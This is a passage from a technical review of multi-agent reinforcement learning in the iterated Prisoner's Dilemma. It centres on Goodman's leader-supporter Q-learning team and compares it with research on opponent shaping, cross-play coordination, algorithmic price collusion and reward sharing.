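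1. Both players defect, and the estimate for D after mutual defection falls from 5 towards its true value of 2.5. Once it drops below 4, the players cooperate after mutual defection. They have learned lose-shift.
2. They now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 7 towards 4.375. Once it drops below 6, they keep cooperating, which gives win-stay, lose-shift.
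3. Cooperation earns 3 points in every bout, so its estimate rises from 6 towards 7.5 and the policy stays the same.

Optimistic initial estimates are essential because the agent doesn't explore. It tries cooperation only when its estimate for defection falls below its untested estimate for cooperation. Self-play also matters because both players share a table and so switch at the same moment. With separate tables, the first player to cooperate might meet a partner that was still defecting, which would lower the first player's estimate for cooperation.

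In this proof the players never make different moves, so their rule of defecting after a betrayal comes from the starting table and is never tested. A second theorem allows exploration. If the exploration and learning rates are small enough, the agent reaches either lose-shift or win-stay, lose-shift with a probability as close to 1 as desired. Lose-shift counts as cooperative in this theorem, even though two players who use it defect in every other bout.

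Bertrand and colleagues ran each combination of learning and exploration rates 100 times, for 2,000 steps, with a discount factor (γ) of 0.6. Cooperation was most common when both rates were small, and it disappeared when the exploration rate reached 0.2. A version with a small neural network played first against a random opponent and then against itself, and reached win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 steps.

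#### The payoffs in Goodman's tournament

Win-stay, lose-shift is a fixed point only if exploration is low and

γ > (T − R)/(R − P)

The left side of the condition reflects how much the agent cares about the next bout. A player who betrays a win-stay, lose-shift partner gains T − R at once. Both players then defect for one bout, so the betrayer loses R − P before cooperation resumes. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the betrayer gains 2 points now and loses 2 in the next bout. With these payoffs, the condition requires a γ above 1, which the model doesn't allow, so the result does not cover this tournament. Bertrand and colleagues' experiments used payoffs with a much smaller temptation, for which γ only had to exceed 0.125.

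Without exploration, the three steps above would work with Goodman's payoffs too, because they never involve T. But cooperation would last only because neither player had tried defecting.

Grim trigger needs a γ of only about one half, so it could support cooperation with these payoffs. But a single exploratory defection sets off its punishment, and two grim-trigger players then defect until they both return to cooperation by chance.

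#### Separate tables that never settle

In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) give each player its own Q-table and keep the exploration and learning rates constant. The same three equilibria appear, but with constant rates, noise in the estimates eventually pushes the players out of each one. Because the players never settle on one pair of policies, the useful measure is how much of the time they cooperate.

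To predict which equilibrium lasts longer, Meylahn and Schäfer compare the values of C and D in each state. The smaller the difference, the more easily a run of unusual results can reverse it, so they rate each equilibrium by its most vulnerable state. By this measure, win-stay, lose-shift outlasts constant defection when

γ > 2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε) · [2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)])

With Goodman's payoffs, the right side is 1.5 when the exploration rate ε is close to zero and about 2 when ε is 0.1, so the formula predicts that defection will dominate at any discount factor.

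The formula was tested on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings, with ten runs of 200 million bouts for each. It scored about 0.91 on a scale where always guessing the same outcome scores at most 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. It was better at predicting when mutual defection would dominate (about 0.95) than when mutual cooperation would (0.6 to 0.7). Grim trigger was almost absent from the simulations, so the one cooperative equilibrium available with Goodman's payoffs may matter little in practice. These tests used exploration rates of at least 0.1, well above the 0.01 limit for Goodman's fixed partner.

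Short runs can give the wrong impression of where such learners end up. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) studies separate learners that choose each move with a probability that rises with its estimated value. With some starting values, the players appeared to be settling into mutual cooperation after 100,000 steps, but this was temporary. Other runs began to oscillate only after millions of steps. Teammates in a Goodman training run play each other for 120,000 bouts in total, so a team that looks stable at the end might still change later.

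### Why the team needs no threat

In the ordinary repeated game, players cooperate through reciprocity, because defecting now would lose them points later. Goodman's supporter has no such reason to cooperate. It meets the leader once per tournament, for a fixed number of bouts, and keeps cooperating while the leader exploits it, even in the last bout, when the leader can no longer reward or punish it.

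The shared prize changes what each move is worth. If the leader defects in a bout, the supporter's cooperation raises the leader's score from 1 to 5 and lowers its own from 1 to 0, so the pot grows by 3 points. If the leader cooperates, the supporter's cooperation gives the leader 3 points instead of 0 and adds 1 point to the pot. Within a bout, cooperating with the leader therefore increases both the team's chance of winning and the size of its prize, which makes cooperation the supporter's dominant move, as defection is in the ordinary game.

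The leader's incentives are more mixed. Defecting against a cooperating supporter gains the leader 2 points but shrinks the pot by 1, so defecting helps the team only while it needs the lead.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) analyses a Q-learner without memory that plays one-shot games against a copy of itself. When exploration is rare and the copy cooperates, the learner's gain from cooperating is close to R − T. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma this is −2, so learning pulls the players away from cooperation. In a Stag Hunt, where cooperation is the best reply to cooperation, it is positive, and it equals 6 with the payoffs used in the paper's Stag Hunt simulations. The shared prize likewise makes cooperation the supporter's best reply, but the agents must still recognise each other and stay ahead of their rivals.

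Agents trained on a shared reward don't learn to retaliate if they never need to. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, trained agents to divide items that each valued differently. Agents rewarded for the sum of both players' results did well with each other, but they kept cooperating with agents trained for individual reward and lost out.

### Taking the partner's learning into account

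Agents with separate rewards need another way to reach cooperation. One is opponent shaping, in which an agent considers how its moves will change what the other agent learns. The first well-known method, LOLA (2018), predicts the other agent's next learning step and chooses an update that will increase its own agent's reward after that step. Agents trained with LOLA learned tit-for-tat in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, but the method needs access to the other agent's parameters, and the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters.

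#### Adding the partner's gains to the update

Duque and colleagues replace the imagined step with a simple correction. An agent's advantage, A₁, is the difference between the expected return from the moves just made and its average return from the same situation. A₂ is the same quantity for the partner. Ordinary training makes a move more likely if A₁ is positive. Advantage Alignment instead uses

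A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · [Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k), over all earlier bouts k] · A₂(t)

where β sets the strength of the correction. If the match has gone well for the agent so far, the sum in brackets is positive, and the agent learns to make moves that benefit its partner. If it has gone badly, the sign flips and the agent learns to make moves that hurt the partner. In matches of 16 bouts, with γ at 0.9 and ten training runs, the agents learned a policy close to tit-for-tat.

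The correction assumes that the partner seeks its own reward and favours moves with higher estimated values. It is zero at any Nash equilibrium, including mutual defection, so it can change the path of learning but cannot move agents out of a bad equilibrium once they are exactly there.

Duque and colleagues also tried the method in a game where seven agents harvest apples, which stop growing back if the agents take too many. Five copies of the trained agent played with two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a baseline exploiter scores 1, their agent averaged 1.63 and the best alternative averaged 0.94. They used the best of ten training runs for this test, so a typical run may do worse.

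Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) applied the same correction to language models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They renamed the moves A and B so that the models would not just recall what they had read about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Several open models started out inclined to cooperate, but ordinary reinforcement learning made them play greedily in this game and in two bargaining games. Models trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with one another and resisted greedy opponents.

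To keep training stable, Piche and colleagues stored earlier versions of each agent and sometimes used them as opponents. This stops an agent from adapting only to the other agent's latest behavior. The method requires the other agent's advantage values during training, but not afterwards.

#### Watching the partner learn

A second approach lets an agent observe its partner over many matches. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) pairs a naive learner, which updates its policy after each batch of matches, with a learning-aware agent, which remembers the whole series and tries to maximise its total reward. The naive learner's updates become part of the learning-aware agent's environment, which removes the non-stationarity as long as the naive learner's learning rule stays the same.

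Their payoffs are 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 2 and −1 when one player betrays the other. Using exact calculations of expected rewards and 32 random starts, they found that:

- A learning-aware agent learns to extort a naive one. It responds in a way that makes cooperation the naive agent's best option but keeps most of the benefit for itself.
- When two such extorters meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and both end up cooperating.
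- A mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents learns to cooperate, while a group of only learning-aware agents remains stuck in mutual defection.

The last result occurs because no agent in a group without naive learners changes its policy during the series, so an agent never sees that its own behaviour can make a partner more cooperative. Neural-network agents reproduced these results in five runs.

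The same reasoning explains when LOLA works. If it simulates only a few learning steps, the simulated partner still resembles another LOLA agent, and the two learn to cooperate. With many steps, the simulated partner becomes easy to exploit, so the agents try to extort each other and their rewards fall.

#### Learning within the match

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, drop the division between naive and learning-aware agents. Their agents are neural networks that play 100-bout matches and can use the history of a match to adapt to their opponent as they play. They face another learner in half of their matches and a fixed program in the other half, without being told which. Each program's probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous bout are chosen at random.

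The agents learned to cooperate with each other under two training methods, with ten runs of each. When Weis and colleagues removed the random programs or revealed the opponent's identity, the agents ended in mutual defection. They argue that varied, unidentified opponents force an agent to adapt during the match, that adapting leaves it open to extortion, and that agents trying to extort each other end up cooperating, as in the earlier work.

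They tested the steps of this argument separately. First they trained an agent only against the random programs and froze it. New agents then learned to extort it, scoring about 0.9 or 1.25 points a bout depending on the training method, where mutual cooperation gives each player 1 point. When two extorters were then trained against each other, one method led to cooperation. With the other, the agents became more cooperative at first, but some runs later collapsed into defection.

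In Goodman's tournament, hidden identities are an obstacle because teammates already want to help each other and have to spend moves finding out whom they are facing. They have the opposite effect in the experiment by Weis and colleagues, where self-interested agents cooperate only because they don't know whom they are facing.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies opponent shaping to language-model agents, and *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) focuses on its update rules. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), an agent learns only from its own reward and models its opponent to sustain cooperation and resist exploitation.

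None of these experiments includes a team prize, and their main purpose is to overcome a conflict of interest that Goodman's teammates don't have. Some of the techniques could still help his team. Training with stored versions of the partner would favour policies that win by enough to survive small changes in its play, and an agent that anticipated its partner's next turn could leave the partner a safer lead. However, neither technique would remove the sudden drop in reward between a narrow win and a narrow loss.

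### Conditions and outcomes

| Conditions | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One shared Q-table, optimistic start, little exploration, γ above (T − R)/(R − P) | Cooperation, usually by win-stay, lose-shift | *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* |
| The same, but with an exploration rate of 0.2 | Defection | *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* |
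| Separate Q-tables, constant exploration, γ above the stability threshold | Constant switching, but mostly away from mutual defection | Meylahn and Schäfer |
| The same, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 | Mostly defection, according to the formula | Meylahn and Schäfer |
| Separate Q-learners that favour moves with higher estimates | Temporary cooperation or late oscillations, depending on the starting values and γ | *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* |
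| Language models, each trained on its own reward | Defection | Piche and colleagues |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperation close to tit-for-tat | Duque and colleagues |
| Learning-aware agents mixed with naive learners | Cooperation among the learning-aware agents, extortion of the naive ones | Meulemans and colleagues |
| Learning-aware agents only | Defection | Meulemans and colleagues |
| Learners mixed with random programs, identities hidden | Cooperation between learners | Weis and colleagues |
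| The same, with identities revealed or no random programs | Defection | Weis and colleagues |
| Two Q-learners with a shared winner-take-all prize, learning in turns | The supporter cooperates and the leader mostly defects; the team swings between winning and losing | Goodman |

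## Can agents from separate training runs work together?

Goodman's teammates learn their signals together, so their wins as a team show only that they can work with each other. A harder test pairs a leader from one training run with a supporter from another and lets them play without further training. The pair should fail if each run arrives at its signals by chance, but should work together at once if the game leads every run to the same signals. Goodman ran such a test in 2018, and Hu, Lerer and colleagues later named it cross-play in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020).

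### What a private code looks like

The usual cross-play score for two runs, A and B, averages the two mixed teams:

XP(A, B) = ½ · [ J(leader A, supporter B) + J(leader B, supporter A) ]

Here J is a team's result, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Researchers compare this score with the average result of the original teams. A large gap means the agents depend on conventions from their own training.

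A team can use a private code in the six-bout tournament. In the hand-written team below, the supporter opens with D and the leader with C, the reverse of the earlier example.

- The reversed leader cooperates in bout 1. If the opponent defected, the leader cooperates once more and then defects to the end. Otherwise it cooperates for as long as the opponent does and defects in the last bout.
- The reversed supporter defects in bout 1. If the opponent also defected, the supporter defects to the end. Otherwise it cooperates in bout 2, and it defects from then on if the opponent defected in that bout. If not, it cooperates in bout 3 as well. It then cooperates to the end if the opponent defected in bout 3 and defects to the end if it didn't.

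The table pairs each leader with each supporter. The scores are those of the team's better member, after the handicap of 18 points.

| Leader | Supporter | Team's best score | Best outsider | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 88 | Defector, 84 | Win |
| Reversed | Reversed | 89 | Defector, 84 | Win |
| Original | Reversed | 68 | Grudge, 77 | Loss |
| Reversed | Original | 73 | Defector, 92 | Loss |

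Both teams whose members trained together win, and both mixed teams lose. When the original leader meets the reversed supporter, both open by defecting, each treats the other as Defector, and they defect for all six bouts.

### Goodman's 20 runs

Goodman reports that 85% of 20 independent training runs had at least one leader-supporter pair that won the tournament. Of those, in 58% of the pairs of runs, both leader-supporter pairings could win. Two runs had three working pairs, which suggests to him that at least one agent could play either role. He concludes that agents trained in the same environment can recognise a suitable partner "more often than not".

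It isn't clear what he counted. Read literally, 85% means 17 of the 20 runs, but a run has only two agents, and they can't form three pairs. The figures make more sense if he counted pairs of runs. Twenty runs make 190 pairs, and each pair allows four mixed teams: two with a leader and a supporter, one with two leaders, and one with two supporters. On this reading, at least one mixed team won in about 161 of the 190 cases, and both leader-supporter teams won in about 94, or 49%. That means about two thirds of all leader-supporter teams won. On the literal reading, the 17 successful runs form 136 pairs, and both leader-supporter teams won in about 79 of them.

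Under either reading, the test is easier than pairing agents from different runs at random, because it matches leaders with supporters. Two randomly drawn agents would have the same role about half the time. Under the first reading, only about a third of randomly drawn teams would win.

The result also lacks a baseline, because Goodman doesn't say how often the 20 original teams won when he tested them. Since teams swing between winning and losing during training, some of the failures may come from teams that were already losing. He also doesn't give the match length for this test or say whether the agents still made random moves.

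The chance level is also missing, and it may not be close to zero. If a copy of tit-for-two-tats replaces the supporter in the six-bout example, the leader still finishes with 88 points after the handicap and Grudge comes second with 86, so the team wins even though the partner has learned nothing. With a copy of any of the other four programs, the team would lose. A win in cross-play is therefore weak evidence that the supporter recognised the leader.

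If two agents from separate training runs lose as a team, that is weak evidence that they failed to recognise each other. Two agents that are both generous to Grudge can each win with a more careful partner but lose together, even if they recognise each other perfectly. A better test would record whether the supporter cooperates after seeing D and then C, and how many points it gives the leader. It would also pair each agent with fixed programs and with untrained Q-tables.

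The 190 pairs are also not independent, since each run appears in 19 of them. Three bad runs would affect 54 pairs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using each run in only one pairing per implementation when estimating uncertainty. Goodman's 20 runs would provide ten such pairings.

### Does the game force the signal?

Goodman attributes the agreement between runs to the five fixed opponents, because reversed signals would hurt the team against them. The reversed team above is a counterexample to the strong form of this explanation. Its leader scores 84 points against the five opponents, and the original leader scores 80. Defector takes 20 points from the two teammates in both versions. The pot is 595 points instead of 550, so each reversed teammate earns 297.5 instead of 275. The leader of an improved version of the original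 team can reach 111 points before the handicap, while no reversed leader can exceed 110. But that small difference comes from the match between the teammates, in which the reversed leader scores nothing in the first bout.

The explanation works better as an account of learning. The original leader can learn its signal by exploiting tit-for-two-tats, before a supporter responds to the signal. The reversed leader must cooperate a second time with an opponent that opened with D. Until a supporter responds to that move, it only loses the leader 1 point against Defector and gives Defector 4. Learners that improve one step at a time would therefore be more likely to find the original code, even though both codes can win.

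If the opponents shape the code, changing them should change it:

- **Opponents.** With a second copy of Grudge in the field, a leader that opens with C could score 105 points against the fixed programs, and one that opens with D at most 95. The leader should then be more likely to open with C. Adding suspicious tit-for-tat, which the supporter can't tell from the leader after two bouts, would favour a longer or different signal.
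- **Payoffs.** If the temptation payoff fell from 5 to 4, exploiting trusting programs would be worth less. A leader that opens with C could then score 81 points against the original five programs, and one that opens with D at most 78.
- **Match length.** Longer matches make extra signalling moves cheaper relative to the whole match. More codes would then be good enough to win, so separate runs might agree less often.

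Goodman tests none of these changes. A direct test would train some teams against one set of opponents and some against another, then combine agents from different teams and compare pairings within the same group to pairings across the two groups.

### Unfamiliar partners in other games

Coordination between independently trained agents is now its own research field, called zero-shot coordination. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) explains that the designers may agree on a learning method but not on the random numbers each run uses.

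Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and earn 1 point, but agents from another run have usually settled on a different one. Strangers who choose among the nine at random would earn 0.11 on average, so the tenth lever is their best choice.

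Their method, Other-Play, leads agents to that choice. During training it randomly relabels anything that can be swapped without changing the game, such as the nine equal levers, so agents can't rely on arbitrary labels. They tested it in Hanabi, where the labels are the card colours. Agents from an existing method averaged 23.97 out of 25 points with their training partners but 2.52 with partners from other runs. Other-Play raised the average with partners from other runs to 15.32, and adding another training task raised it to 22.07.

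Other-Play couldn't relabel C and D in Goodman's tournament, because swapping them would change the payoffs. But the two learners are interchangeable, so which one becomes the leader is arbitrary, and agents from separate runs could both be leaders or both be supporters. Goodman's test avoids this problem by pairing a leader from one run with a supporter from the other.

Removing arbitrary conventions can leave agents with nothing to coordinate on. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two agents must pick the same card out of five. Other-Play stops each run from developing a favourite card but gives the agents no way to choose one. Benintendi and colleagues let each agent see which objects its partner is attending to, and this improved cross-play in all three games they tried. In Goodman's game,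 the opening moves already provide a signal within the match.

High cross-play scores can also mean that every run learned the same narrow habit, such as always walking clockwise around a kitchen. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) warn of this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, so they also paired agents from different training methods. Their own method trains an agent with a single partner across a huge number of randomly generated kitchens. On five well-known kitchens excluded from its training, the agent coordinated better with new partners than agents trained on those kitchens did. On 100 new kitchens, two methods that vary the partner's behaviour in a single kitchen scored zero.

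*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also reports that agents coordinate better with new partners, including people, after training in variants of a game that block some of its states. For Goodman's agents, the equivalent would be changing the fixed opponents between episodes. That might produce a more general way of recognising teammates, or make a short signal impossible.

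Goodman's training runs used the same code as well as the same opponents. To see whether sharing code matters, Wolski and colleagues varied the details of an Other-Play program and kept the eleven versions that performed well. Partners from the same version averaged 4.89 points and partners from different versions averaged 4.85, so shared code made no clear difference. Wolski and colleagues tested only one game and did not use Q-learning.

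Current coding agents can coordinate without training together. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote complete policies as programs and improved them through self-play. In one kitchen of the game Overcooked V2, policies that GPT-6 Astra wrote in separate sessions averaged 211 points together and 213 with copies of themselves. Policies from ordinary self-play training averaged 40 with partners from separate runs and 195 with copies of themselves. The model couldn't name any of the game's six standard kitchens, so it probably hadn't memorised solutions to them. But its sessions share everything it learned before the experiment, which may help them make the same choices. Goodman's Q-tables don't share any such knowledge, so their agreement has to come from the game and the training procedure.

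### Learners that keep or change partners

Q-learners in simulated markets are a closer comparison. They usually fail to coordinate with agents from other training runs. In these experiments, two sellers repeatedly set prices and often learn to keep them above the competitive level. A collusion index is 0 for the competitive outcome and 1 for the monopoly outcome.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) trained 1,024 pairs, stopped all learning and matched sellers from different pairs. The index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell just as far when both sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price. These sellers had learned the same price but different ways of returning to it from other situations, because those situations had rarely come up in training.

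Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn found the same breakdown earlier, in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022). When both the rival and its costs changed, the index fell by 72% on average. Sellers still coordinated with new partners when each could see only its own last price, because it couldn't adapt to one rival's behaviour. That restriction wouldn't work for Goodman's supporter, which has to see its partner's moves to recognise it.

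Several differences could explain why his agents did better than the re-matched sellers when paired with partners from other training runs. His agents start every match with the same empty history, whereas the re-matched sellers started from every possible pair of previous prices. The same five opponents also appear in every run and reward the same opening. His teammates share a prize, so neither has a reason to exploit the other's trust. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

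Changing partners during training might also prevent private codes. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) tested how such changes affect prices. In each run, four sellers either kept the same partner for 8,000 rounds or switched partners at random after each episode, which averaged 50 rounds. Each seller had a language model attached, but a Q-table set the prices. Across 40 runs, the experiment also varied whether sellers could see their rival's prices and whether they could send messages.

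Keeping the same partner raised profits by 0.27 of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35), with a gain in all 20 pairs of runs. Profits also rose when sellers couldn't see their rival's prices and so couldn't punish a price cut. In those runs, the gain was 0.52 by the end of training. When prices were visible, the final gain was 0.15, and the interval included zero. In a follow-up with ordinary Q-learners, having one permanent partner raised profits by 0.23 compared with random switching, while having about three raised them by only 0.05.

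Arslan and colleagues then paired sellers that had kept one partner with sellers they hadn't trained with. Profits fell by 0.18 on the same scale. Sellers used to switching partners also did worse with strangers, so the drop may not be due only to dependence on a particular partner. Among the ordinary Q-learners, sellers that had switched lost 0.18 and those with permanent partners lost 0.28, but the difference was too uncertain to rule out zero. Switching partners during training clearly weakened coordination, and it's unclear whether it made coordination easier to transfer.

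Goodman's learners keep the same teammate for all 20,000 episodes. Rotating teammates would reward a code that works with several partners, but each learner would then have to adapt to more than one changing policy. Adapting might be easier for them than it was for the sellers, because teammates share the prize and each seller earned only its own profit.

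## When a member's interest differs from the team's

Goodman's two learners split the pot evenly, so each earns the same whichever of them leads. If the leader kept more than the supporter, both would still benefit from a team win, but each would earn more as the leader.

### Unequal shares

The following two-agent model is only an illustration. Each agent chooses to lead or support without knowing its partner's choice. The team wins only if the roles differ. The supporter then receives a share s of the pot and the leader gets the rest. The table gives each agent's share, with A's first.

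| | B leads | B supports |
|---|---|---|
| **A leads** | 0, 0 | 1 − s, s |
| **A supports** | s, 1 − s | 0, 0 |

The six-bout example fits the assumption that a team with two identical roles loses. Two copies of the team's leader would finish with 68 points each after the handicap, behind Grudge's 77. Two copies of the team's supporter would finish with 62, far behind Defector's 92.

When s is one half, the agents only need to coordinate, because neither cares which role it gets. When s is smaller, both prefer to lead. Suppose B leads with probability p. A then expects (1 − p)(1 − s) from leading and ps from supporting. The two are equal when

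p = 1 − s

If both agents lead with this probability, neither can gain by changing its own policy, so this is an equilibrium in random choices. The team wins when exactly one of them leads, which happens with probability

2p(1 − p) = 2s(1 − s)

| Supporter's share | Chance that each agent leads | Chance that the team wins | Expected share per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 40% | 60% | 48% | 24% |
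| 25% | 75% | 37.5% | 18.75% |
| 10% | 90% | 18% | 9% |

If the supporter's share is 10%, each agent gets 9% of the pot on average. If the agents could agree on their roles, even the supporter would do better, because it would get its 10% every time.

The low winning rates apply to agents that can't settle their roles beforehand, such as agents from separate training runs. Partners that train together may avoid the problem. For any s above zero, one agent leading and the other supporting is also an equilibrium, because a supporter that switches to leading gets nothing. The random equilibrium is unstable. If one agent leads slightly more often than 1 − s, its partner does better by always supporting, and the roles separate. Learners with unequal shares could therefore still form a winning team, though Goodman didn't test this. The larger share would go to whichever agent happened to commit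 to leading first.

A member's interest can conflict with the team's because each member's share of the pot depends on its role. If agent A always received 90% of the pot, no matter which agent led, both agents would still rank every outcome in the same order.

Unequal shares can also help a team when its members choose how hard to work. *Dividing the Spoils* (2026) models two teams that fight an odd number of one-on-one battles, and the team that wins the majority wins overall. Each manager promises the players shares of a budget that is paid out only if the team wins. A player's best share depends on how strongly the player responds to rewards, how evenly matched the player's battle is and how much that battle matters for the team's victory. Goodman's agents don't choose how hard to work, so an even split doesn't hurt the team.

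### What supporters gain

The 2004 recreation of the Axelrod contest ranked programs by score and gave supporters nothing for their leader's success. The statistician Cosma Shalizi objected in *Strong Reciprocity Rules OK* (2004) that the Southampton supporters had "exactly no incentive to participate in the arrangement". He described a mutant that uses the team's code to recognise leaders, defects against them and plays tit-for-tat with everyone else. This mutant should outscore a loyal supporter, and once such mutants replace the supporters, the leaders lose their advantage. He therefore doubted that such teams would appear in real social dilemmas.

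The six-bout example shows how much this argument depends on the prize. Suppose the supporter plays tit-for-tat but defects for the rest of the match once it has seen D and then C. Its own total rises from 78 points to 86, while its leader's falls from 106 to 89, or 71 after the handicap, and Grudge wins with 86. The supporter gains 8 points from this change if only its own score counts, but loses 275 under Goodman's rule.

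Even a small share of the prize would keep a supporter loyal. If it kept its own points and also received 2% of the 550-point pot, the extra 11 points would outweigh the 8 it could gain by betraying its leader. But such a small share would make the contest over who leads much worse.

Shalizi made a similar point about biology, arguing that supporters unrelated to their leaders would die out. If they are related, as with the sterile workers of social insects, a supporter's sacrifice helps spread genes the two share. The payoffs then have to include the relative's success, so in his view the game is no longer really a Prisoner's Dilemma. A shared prize changes the game in the same way.

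Readers of *Iterated PD* (Bertram, 2004), a blog post about the contest, debated whether the result had any wider relevance. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that the team's average score was apparently low, so it had won only because the contest rewarded the top places. When another reader asked what the supporters got out of it, a third replied that soldiers and religious martyrs also give up everything for a group. Patri Friedman answered that soldiers and martyrs use up resources before they die, while the extra programs had cost nothing to enter. His objection applies less to Goodman's team, which has only two members and pays for its single supporter with half the prize.

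### Formats that punish low scorers

If supporters always score badly, an organiser can weaken a team by removing low scorers and running the tournament again. Baranski and colleagues proposed three formats that do this, and Rogers and colleagues tested their own team in each:

- **Ecological.** The population keeps its size, but high scorers get more copies in the next round robin and low scorers get fewer. This continues until only one type of player is left. Rogers and colleagues filled each new population by repeatedly drawing two players at random and copying the one with the higher score.
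- **Remove worst overall.** After each round robin, the player with the lowest total over all the round robins so far drops out, until one remains.
- **Remove worst.** The player with the lowest score in the latest round robin drops out, whatever its earlier results.

The next table shows how often a team member won at 10% noise. Rogers and colleagues ran 500 tournaments for each setting, against the same 18 rivals as before.

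| Format | Two members | Three members | Four members | Five members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove worst overall | 77% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ecological | 61% | 77% | 88% | 94% |
| Remove worst | 46% | 49% | 51% | 55% |
| Single round robin, for comparison | 48% | 86% | 92% | 96% |

Removing the worst player in the whole field helped the team, because under noise the supporters rank just below their leader and the outsiders drop out first. A team of five starts as 22% of the field and makes up 38% once ten outsiders have gone, so the leader meets supporters more often and gains more from them.

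The other two formats rely on a single round robin at each step, so an unlucky result can eliminate a good player. This matters most in the format that drops the worst player of the latest round robin, because each score depends on fewer matches as the field shrinks. Even there, the team of five won 55% of the time, while the next most successful player, a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, won 20%. When Rogers and colleagues repeated the round robins at each step to reduce the role of luck, the team did better in all three formats.

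This defence fails without noise because reciprocating programs cooperate steadily with one another, which leaves the supporters at the bottom of the ranking. The supporters drop out, and the leader loses its source of extra points. Baranski and colleagues found all three formats moderately effective against teams in noise-free tournaments.

Noise helps constant defection, which is how supporters treat outsiders. When the 18 rivals played with no team present, constant defection ranked 15th without noise and fifth with it. Its average rose from 2.175 points a bout to 2.278, while the average of Adaptive, the best noise-free program, fell from 2.888 to 2.329. The supporters' high rank also depends on the field, since they did much worse in the noisy 2005 competition, which had several hostile teams.

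These tests show that loyal supporters can survive selection under noise, but they don't include Shalizi's mutant, a supporter that defects against its leader. The mutant would save almost one point a bout in its match with the leader, which would raise its average across a field of 23 by about 0.03 points a bout. The four loyal supporters' averages differed by only 0.004, so the mutant would probably finish above them. The team's precautions against impostors wouldn't stop it either, because it already has both code words. Rogers and colleagues left open whether a team is stable under evolution and how its members might exploit one another.

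One way to protect a team from such mutants is to let the same program play both leader and supporter. In the hand-written design by Li and colleagues, every member may take either role in the next generation, so a supporter's sacrifice can help copies of its own program. Goodman instead rewards the supporter directly.

### How much reward teammates need to share

A designer can also reward each agent with a mixture of its own points and its teammate's. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) calculates the largest share of their own reward that players can keep while still preferring to cooperate. In its two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, that share is three quarters. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends this measure to games with many steps.

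The limit is lower with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Let each player keep a fraction k of its points and give the rest to the other player. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5k, so cooperating is better if k is below 0.6. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5(1 − k) and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better if k is below 0.8. Cooperating is therefore better against both only if each player keeps less than 60% of its points.

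When k is between 0.6 and 0.8, a player does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. If k is 0.7, for example, a player who exploits a cooperator gets 3.5 points, the cooperator gets 1.5, and neither gains by switching. Partial sharing can therefore produce a leader and a supporter in a single bout, but both players would rather be the leader, as in the model with unequal shares.

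#### Teams that share points equally

*Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) studies agents that meet outsiders as well as teammates. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b, where b is larger than c. Teammates share their rewards equally.

Suppose an agent meets a teammate with probability ν and can't tell which team its opponent belongs to. Cooperating with a teammate gains the pair b − c, or (b − c)/2 each. Cooperating with an outsider loses c. Cooperation therefore pays if

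ν(b − c)/2 ≥ (1 − ν)c

which simplifies to ν ≥ 2c/(b + c). If the cost is 1 and the benefit 5, at least a third of an agent's meetings must be with teammates. If the benefit is 2, the fraction rises to two thirds.

In the experiments, 30 deep Q-learners formed teams of various sizes and saw their opponent's team number. With five teams of six, an agent met a teammate in a fifth of its matches. The agents quickly learned to cooperate with teammates, whether the benefit of cooperation was 2 or 5. They defected against outsiders when the benefit was 2 but cooperated with them when it was 5, even though they could have gained by defecting.

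The formula doesn't explain this second result, and it doesn't quite fit these agents because they could tell outsiders from teammates. In later work, Radke and colleagues suggested that shared rewards make the outcome of each move less variable and that cooperating with teammates gives the agents strong positive feedback. Whatever the cause, the result suggests that learners can develop habits that their rewards don't strictly support.

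#### Adding some self-interest

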